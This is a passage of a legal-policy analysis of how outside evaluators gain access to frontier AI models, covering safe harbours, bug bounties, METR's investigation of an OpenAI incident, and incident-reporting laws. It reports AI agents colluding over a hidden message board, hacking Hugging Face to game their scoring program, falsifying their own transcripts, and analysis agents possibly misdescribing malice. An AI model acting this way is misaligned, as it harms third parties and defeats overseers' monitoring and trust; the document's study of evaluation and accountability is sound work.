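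HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says the exemption was refused partly because there was too little evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred anyone. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Perlmutter also thought the harm came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from the statute. An official told IPWatchdog, in *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), that the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

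The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that, although the Office refused the exemption, it also said that common AI testing techniques do not, by themselves, violate section 1201. If that is right, people who use those techniques already have the privilege that the petition sought. Less common techniques remain risky, and a court could disagree with the Office. Even a full exemption would have left companies free to close accounts, the problem Perlmutter had identified. Exemptions are considered every three years, so the next round should end in 2027.

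### The open letter and the example of software security

In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed an open letter about these risks, asking companies to provide basic protections and more equitable access for good-faith research, according to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance's (ARVA's) post *Safe Harbor Letter*. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024), which supported the copyright exemption, later cited the number of signatures as a sign of a widespread chilling effect. The signatures show widespread worry, but not how many tests people abandoned because of section 1201, which is what the Copyright Office wanted to know.

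The signatories wanted a protection that software security researchers often have. Many software companies publish vulnerability disclosure policies, which set out how outsiders may look for flaws and report them. These companies often promise not to sue people who follow the rules, and some also pay for reports through bug bounties.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how far 264 AI vendors had adopted this practice. Of these vendors, 36 per cent had no channel for reports and only 18 per cent mentioned AI-specific problems. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 per cent contained some safe-harbour clause, against 18 per cent of the rest. The sample includes travel websites and data-analysis firms as well as frontier developers, so these averages are weak evidence about any one leading company.

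All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaking, only three accepted reports of that. Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks were that they affect only the user's own session and that preventing them fully may be infeasible. These are sensible reasons not to pay a bounty, since bounties are meant to find bugs that engineers can fix. But an evaluator wants to know how easily people can get dangerous help from a model, which matters even more if there is no fix.

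### Three separate promises

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith testing will not lead to legal action or loss of an account. A company can offer one of these protections without the other. Longpre and colleagues drafted commitments for companies to adopt. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, launched its own standard text, as SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reported. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the text builds on the Justice Department's policy.

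| Promise | Researcher's entitlement | Draft by Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to sue | Privilege to test, plus a claim not to be sued | Treats the research as authorised, waives conflicting terms and rules out legal action | Much the same |
| Not to close the account | Claim against interference | "All reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts; appeals; reinstatement | No promise |
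| Not to withdraw the protection halfway | Immunity | No promise | Covers research reported "while this program is active" |

The first promise has two parts, authorisation and a commitment not to sue. When the company authorises a test, it cancels the researcher's duty not to run it, which gives her a privilege. If the company only promises not to sue, her test is still a breach, but the company has a duty not to sue over it. That promise binds only the company, so a prosecutor could still bring charges, whereas access that the company authorised is hard to charge as unauthorised. Neither part protects her if the output itself is illegal, as some sexual images are in many countries.

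To implement the second promise, Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or nonprofits approve researchers, who would then work through the institution's own access keys. The institution would be responsible for any misuse. In Hohfeld's terms, it would hold a power, because its approval would give the researcher permission. The University of Michigan has already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

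Without the third promise, a developer can withdraw the other two during a project. Suppose a researcher spends three months testing a model under HackerOne's text, and the company closes its programme the day before she reports. The wording appears to leave her unprotected for work that the company had invited. A court might hold the company to a promise she had relied on, but she would have to go to court to find out. A clause stating that closure affects only tests begun afterwards would give her an immunity for work already under way.

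A company can also keep control by deciding who qualifies for protection. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A promise on those terms gives researchers little protection, because the company can decide that it doesn't apply. Longpre and colleagues regard removing this discretion as the most important requirement of a legal safe harbour.

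Legislation could solve both problems. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, proposed that Congress create a safe harbour by statute. No company could then revoke the protection, though Congress could. A court would decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

### What companies offer now

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Companies have since opened more channels for reports, but evaluators still get permission to jailbreak models mainly by applying or being invited.

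In 2024, after reading a draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research", but Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026), which covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope except in occasional private campaigns. One of these, the *Bio Bug Bounty*, requires researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

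Anthropic runs bounties through HackerOne for security flaws and for weaknesses in its classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, users can also report jailbreaks by email. But inviting users to report jailbreaks does not clearly authorise them to attempt any, and the usage policy requires authorisation in advance. Anthropic also lets people apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its disclosure programme has since moved to the bug bounty. HackerOne's record of the old programme lists the platform's safe harbour for security research, but the entry for the AI version of that safe harbour is blank.

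Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded that Google accepted reports of extracted training data and stolen models but excluded jailbreaks, while Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that Google later created a separate AI reward programme, after its managers admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear".

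A safe harbour usually covers only research within the developer's policy, so the ordinary terms of service apply to everything else. A test doesn't breach those terms merely because it is out of scope for a bounty. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against some outside evaluators.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers on what they disclose, and now checks whether each one discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. Because this measures only disclosure, a good mark would not mean that the policy protects anyone.

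One company's policy cannot fully address the reporting of flaws that affect several companies. A flaw in a model can appear in every product built on it, and a jailbreak that works on one developer's model may work on another's. HackerOne's text includes a warning that it does not bind third parties, so a researcher who checks a second company's model needs that company's permission too. Piao and colleagues describe proposals for standard flaw reports, legal protection for those who file them, and a system for relaying reports along the supply chain. With such a relay, a researcher could report a flaw once and leave other companies to test their own systems.

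### The objection from misuse

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may use the same prompts as a researcher testing whether a model will provide them. A safe harbour could therefore give malicious users an excuse when a company catches them.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. To qualify, they would have to test only permitted systems, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Someone who obtained dangerous instructions and told nobody would not qualify. Brundage and colleagues likewise reject blanket immunity and would require researchers to show they had met the conditions. Under HackerOne's definition, withholding findings until the company pays also counts against good faith.

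This reply works well for lawsuits, because a company loses little by waiting until the facts are clear before it sues. It works less well for account suspensions, which stop harmful requests immediately. If a company had to establish bad faith first, a malicious user could continue in the meantime. Longpre and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is telling malicious users from honest researchers. Advance approval by a university would help, but it brings back gatekeeping, particularly if companies choose only a few partners. For most research, a quick independent appeal with a duty to reinstate seems the better compromise. The company can still suspend an account at once, and an honest researcher loses a few days rather than the whole project. Advance approval is easier to justify for tests that could produce instructions for a biological weapon.

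### The limits of permission

Outside researchers have done useful work with permission alone. They have found that safeguards fail in languages with little training data, and that customers can remove a model's safety training through the company's own fine-tuning service. Models with downloadable weights are especially convenient because researchers can run them on their own computers, without an account that the company could close. The licences for these models can still end. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 2 terminated if someone used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. That person would then lose the privilege of using the model, though the file would still run.

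An external evaluator testing a hosted model often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model, a filter or the user interface. The developer may also change or retire the model before she can repeat her test. A safe harbour doesn't oblige the developer to keep the old version running or to show her its monitoring logs. If the developer has not released a model, permission to test it is useless to her until the developer agrees to give her access.

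## Access by agreement: invited investigations and voluntary testing

A developer can give an invited evaluator things that no safe harbour covers, such as unreleased models, internal transcripts and time with its staff. Her legal position then depends almost entirely on her agreement with the developer.

### What a contract adds to an invitation

A contract gives the evaluator claims against the developer, but only to what the developer promises in it. If the contract lists 300 transcripts, the evaluator has no claim to the 301st, even if she needs it. The developer also usually keeps some powers, such as the power to decide which questions and dates the work covers, remove information from the report, or end the work early. When it marks a passage as confidential, for example, the evaluator loses her privilege of publishing that passage and acquires a duty not to.

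Even a clear claim can be hard to enforce. Damages compensate for a loss, and an unpaid evaluator may have little financial loss to show. Courts in common-law countries only sparingly order a party to do what it promised, and the company may have retired the model before a court does so. The evaluator may also be reluctant to sue a company that she hopes will invite her again.

A public commitment is weaker still, since it usually names no promisee. If it is only a general pledge of external testing, there is also nothing an evaluator can do to accept it. In the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893), the company had advertised a £100 reward to anyone who used its smoke ball as directed and still caught influenza. Mrs Carlill used it as directed and caught influenza, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay. The advertisement addressed the whole public, but it specified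 what a person had to do and what she would get in return, so she could accept the offer by doing it. A bug bounty with fixed rewards comes close to this.

A regulator may be able to act on a broken pledge. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises safety tests it never runs may be deceiving its customers. But that power belongs to the Commission, and an evaluator can only complain to it, as anyone can. The Commission can decide to do nothing.

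### OpenAI's invitation after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that scored their tasks, so they could fool it.

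Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They agreed the scope with OpenAI on July 29 and published their report on August 26. The table classifies the agreement's terms as the report describes them, but the agreement's wording could give METR a firmer claim to some items.

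| Term | What happened | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Seven questions | Both sides agreed them at the start | METR had a privilege to investigate these, and no claim to material on anything else |
| Dates in scope, June 26 to July 13 | OpenAI set them | Power of OpenAI |
| Six days on site | The original plan was two days; OpenAI invited the team back twice | Privilege to be there, and no claim to return |
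| About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | METR asked for more data several times and OpenAI provided much of it | METR could ask and OpenAI could refuse |
| Conversations with nine researchers | METR asked to speak to them | Privilege for staff to talk, with no evident duty to |
| About $400,000 of API credits | OpenAI supplied them free | Privilege to use the service, and no evident claim to a fixed amount |
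| No payment | METR's standing policy | No claim to a fee |
| Describing the scope and terms | OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could do this in general terms | Privilege, apparently with an immunity from redaction |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any other non-public information | Power of OpenAI |
| At most thirty direct quotations from chains of thought | METR's private report had over 100 | Duty of METR, created when OpenAI set the limit |

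Six of the seven questions closely matched ones that METR had proposed in July for incidents of this kind. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the hacking test had itself contributed to the misbehaviour. This was the question most likely to produce an answer that helped the company, but it was also sensible. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

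The agreement left out three other questions from METR's proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI explained the dates by saying that a model first gained administrator access to an important internal system on June 26, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. But METR could not investigate the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training from May, or the continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, both of which OpenAI had disclosed.

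The limits on scope kept the company's conduct out of the report. The *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. METR's report can neither support nor contradict that account, because none of its seven questions concerned what managers knew.

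### How the evidence grew

At the start of its visit, METR received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, along with a partial reconstruction of the message board. It asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board's 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. The full copy came late on the last day of the visit. METR therefore wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited the team back.

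On August 3, before the second visit, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. METR offered to continue without the data if it could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting everything would take much longer.

During the second visit, METR checked how complete its transcripts were by picking messages from the board and searching for the agents that had written them. It could find the agents behind only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that METR had roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the team a third time and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI had chosen these with a simple search that METR could understand and check. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and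 nearly all the others to a particular agent.

METR learned only on its third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. It found such tampering in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of it apparently small tests. A report published after the second visit would have left this out, and no published term obliged OpenAI to arrange the third visit.

METR did have some leverage, because its drafts described the gaps in the data and so gave OpenAI a reason to fill them before publication. OpenAI may equally have wanted a thorough account for its own purposes. Still, an evaluator who is free to publish the limits of her evidence has some bargaining power, even without a claim to better evidence.

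METR could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so it had to request each dataset and accept the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, although it saw no sign of redaction.

METR had too much material to read by hand, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, for most of the analysis. OpenAI switched off filters that had obstructed the work and raised the usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. But copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. METR caught its analysis agents making errors and describing malicious behaviour too charitably, and it could not rule out that they had lied. Credits for another company's model would have reduced METR's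 dependence on OpenAI's model, though OpenAI would have had good reason to object to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

### Redaction and the next invitation

Almost everything METR learned at OpenAI was non-public, so OpenAI's power to redact covered nearly all of METR's evidence. METR's main protection was a statement at the top of the report about whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that the report did not disclose. According to that statement, it had not. The redactions METR mentions include details of how the main model was trained and some technical counts, which OpenAI withheld as intellectual property.

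Because of the limit on quotations, METR had to paraphrase many passages of the agents' reasoning, and it marks parts of some paraphrases as uncertain. Readers can't compare the paraphrases with the original words, which makes it harder to judge what an agent was trying to do.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR had not seen that report beforehand, and checking its claims was out of scope, so the shared date does not mean METR endorsed it.

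OpenAI also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of METR's drafts, and METR made changes in response. The published terms did not oblige it to, but METR acknowledges it was aware that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions, praises OpenAI for being "very forthcoming" and says the exercise set a strong precedent.

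Both the praise and the admission are believable. OpenAI didn't have to invite anyone, and it repeatedly gave METR more than the original plan required. That also meant METR had something to lose by offending OpenAI. This pressure comes from OpenAI's privilege of declining the next investigation, which an agreement about one incident leaves intact, however well it is drafted. A contract covering every serious incident for several years would help, at least until it came up for renewal.

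### METR's pilot with four companies

METR had negotiated different terms earlier in 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May. It assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them very hard to shut down. METR produced a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages covering all four, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised it on the agreements.

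Besides access to models, each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its capabilities were improving. METR also drew on the findings of an embedded evaluator at Anthropic.

In some earlier engagements, METR had to submit its reports for the company's approval. The pilot agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, but each company decided which of its own non-public information METR could disclose. A company could therefore hold METR to a duty of confidentiality about a particular fact, but had no power to stop it from publishing its conclusions. METR sent the companies a draft as notice a week before publication, without asking for permission, and made minor edits in response.

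Companies' control over which facts are published still affects how well a report can support its conclusions. METR says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to the level of risk, which it describes as a subjective judgment. Readers may therefore have seen weaker support for some claims than METR had.

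The agreements also gave each company a power to withdraw silently at any point before it approved the disclosure of any of its information. Nothing suggests that a fifth company took part and left, but the terms would probably have hidden its involvement. If companies with alarming results are the most likely to leave, a report produced on these terms will make the industry look safer than it is.

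METR says it offered the silent exit partly to maintain good relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reader commenting on METR's summary objected that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

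This is probably true of routine assessments, which a company can skip without anyone noticing, but less so after a public incident, when the company needs someone credible to explain what happened. That may be part of why OpenAI kept inviting METR back in August. But a system that depends on bad publicity will work best after the harm has occurred.

METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. It has tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

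### Testing by government institutes

Government institutes also test models by agreement. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both formerly called AI safety institutes. In August 2024, the American institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. It said these would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and that the parties would collaborate on research into risks. Later that year, the two institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

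The agency did not explain in its announcement how early the institute would receive a model, whether it would get a helpful-only version, who would decide what it could publish, or what would happen if a company refused. A memorandum of understanding often records what the parties intend to do without creating legal duties, but a court would ask whether the parties meant to be bound, whatever the document's title. We cannot tell from the announcement whether the institute had a claim to the next model or only expected to receive it.

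When the two governments set up their institutes, neither gave its institute a statutory power to demand a model. Both institutes have practical advantages over a private laboratory. They can use classified knowledge to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and companies that hope for government contracts or favourable rules have reasons to cooperate with them.

### Commitments made by groups of companies

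Companies have also made joint promises. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced the first major set in July 2023, in which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) added a second group that September. These public commitments named no expert and set no minimum amount of testing, so a company could choose a sympathetic tester, allow a few days' work and still claim to have complied.

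At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Their only commitment on outside evaluation was to consider the results "as appropriate". The promise to publish was more useful to evaluators, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with the risk threshold it has stated. But evaluators still had no claim to the information they would need for that comparison.

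The Trump administration produced two further arrangements in 2026. The first began with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued at the beginning of June according to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Officials then spent two months writing a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted the framework at a White House meeting in early August, and that the administration did not plan to publish it. The public therefore doesn't know which models it covers or what thresholds apply.

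In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the text of its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Their request matters because companies keep voluntary commitments mainly to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken a commitment they cannot read. The government may have good security reasons to keep some test methods secret, but these would hardly justify concealing what happens when a company refuses a review.

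The second arrangement is a public document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed and that President Trump published on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while other accounts call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball, its four points include controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, measures to stop models from hacking into systems, independent audits, and an independent board-level committee to review reports on the controls.

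Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. If the companies made their promise to the administration, the administration can release them from it without evaluators' consent. The promise of audits also doesn't give any particular auditor a claim. Trump sounded doubtful about outside inspection, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". When he listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to treat a broken promise as deception.

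*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left other questions of AI governance unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race would reduce the risks.

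The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board could change evaluators' position if it had legal authority to order access, but a purely advisory one would not.

For now, the accord's value to evaluators depends on the contracts the six companies sign with their auditors. Those contracts could give an auditor claims to specific records by specific dates, which the accord does not. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR examine their internal models in the pilot. xAI and Nvidia had not taken part, so they may have to change the most to keep the promise of independent audits.

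## Duties to report: incidents and risk assessments

Some duties to disclose arise without a contract or a request. When a certain event occurs, the developer must report it to a named public body within a set time. California and the European Union already have such rules for frontier AI, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. In all three places, the developer writes the report and the state holds the corresponding claim. An evaluator benefits only if someone publishes the report or passes it to her.

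Before these laws, most companies disclosed little about incidents. CalMatters (2025) reported in December that only three of the 13 companies in a Stanford University study regularly produced incident reports.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

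A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Catastrophic risks are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evade control.

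The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess these risks, and the company must comply with it. This gives legal force to pledges that evaluators usually can't enforce. If a company's framework promises outside testing before every major release, the company can face a penalty for skipping a test. But the company owes this duty to the state, and the company decides what the duty contains. It can write that it uses outside testers where it considers them useful. It can also weaken a firm promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

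Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release, so a developer can give an evaluator early access without publishing a report first. Internal use doesn't count either, so a company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it.

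The state learns somewhat more about such models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In recommendations accompanying its publication *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, points out that this duty covers only the assessments a company chooses to conduct. A company can therefore reduce what it has to report by conducting fewer assessments. The company's framework limits this a little, because it must cover internal use and the company must follow it.

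Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

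Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, and only large developers are subject to them. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under these provisions. On Cullison's strict reading of Hohfeld, a duty requires civil liability, so the smaller company arguably has no duty to report.

### New York and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now closely follows SB 53. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and the amended one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

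New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's and harder to postpone. The clock can start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if the developer has not formally concluded that one has. A developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the state's agreement. The responsible office, within the Department of Financial Services, can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident. In Hohfeld's terms, the office has a power to add to developers' duties, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no similar power.

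Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. These providers must report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The voluntary Code of Practice gives its signatories fixed deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

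| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Discovering a critical safety incident | Determining, or having reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred | A serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
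| Recipient | Cal OES; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
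| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

A company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million under the European rules, but at most $1 million per violation in California. However, the Commission could not impose fines under the European rules until August 2026, so the European duty could not yet be enforced with fines in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

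A federal law could replace part of the state systems. Both states let their agencies designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent, and developers may then follow it instead of the state rule. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee that California would. One candidate is the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on June 25. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), it would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department, which would also decide which models the law covers. Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also has reporting rules.

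### How a definition can empty a duty

A strict deadline is worth little if few events start it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
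- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

If a foreign state steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft is not reportable under the first of these. SB 53's separate whistleblower rules, however, count theft of weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property loss.

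New York first passed a wider definition. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a "safety incident" could include a model acting autonomously without a user's request, unauthorised access to its weights, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. The original bill, on the New York State Senate's website, required the event to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but did not require anyone to have been hurt. The March amendment repealed this definition before it applied. The definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, since the agents acted autonomously and got around OpenAI's controls.

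Goyal and colleagues state that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53 because the Act defines incidents narrowly. Nobody has reported an injury, or damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. LawAI considers that category too uncertain to rely on, since no developer can judge with confidence whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It is also not publicly known whether training the main model involved exceeded 10²⁶ operations, so the Act may not have covered that model.

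The incident arguably does fall within the Act. Some agents falsified their own transcripts, which looks like a deceptive technique against OpenAI's monitoring. The exception for evaluations applies only to tests designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. The Act lists evading a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and one clause requires the Act to be construed liberally to serve its purposes. But METR found that the tampering apparently consisted of small tests, which OpenAI could argue reveal little about the danger of 50 deaths. Although a court would probably hesitate to impose a penalty on such a contested reading, the incident is not as clearly outside the Act as Goyal and colleagues suggest. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident is reportable, and if it decides against reporting, the state may never learn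 that the Act arguably applied.

### The same incident under European law

The EU's definition of a serious incident has a different problem. Legislators wrote it for AI systems, meaning models set up for particular uses, and never adapted it when they added rules for the models themselves. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks harm to property is the only category that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. A literal reading of the definition therefore excludes the attack.

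In its guidelines, the Commission interprets it more widely, counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. One example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. Here the model is the attacker, so LawAI infers that the guidelines also cover a model's attacks on others. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports this reading, because signatories must report when their model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to a serious breach. LawAI adds that EU courts consider a provision's purpose as well as its wording, and that incident reports exist to inform the regulator about systemic risks.

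This is a good argument for how the AI Office should apply the rule. It is a weaker basis for a fine, since neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. A company could reply that penalties need a clear basis in the legislation and that the Act's list of harms doesn't mention cyberattacks.

It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to models that a company has not placed on the EU market. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model used in the attack. But the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident within the Act, and that the report then had to cover the internal model too, because it was the main model in the attack. An incident involving only internal models might not have to be reported.

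OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty partly explains this. The one report doesn't show whether OpenAI accepts the wider reading, because a company may report an incident without believing that it must.

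### Proposals for a wider trigger

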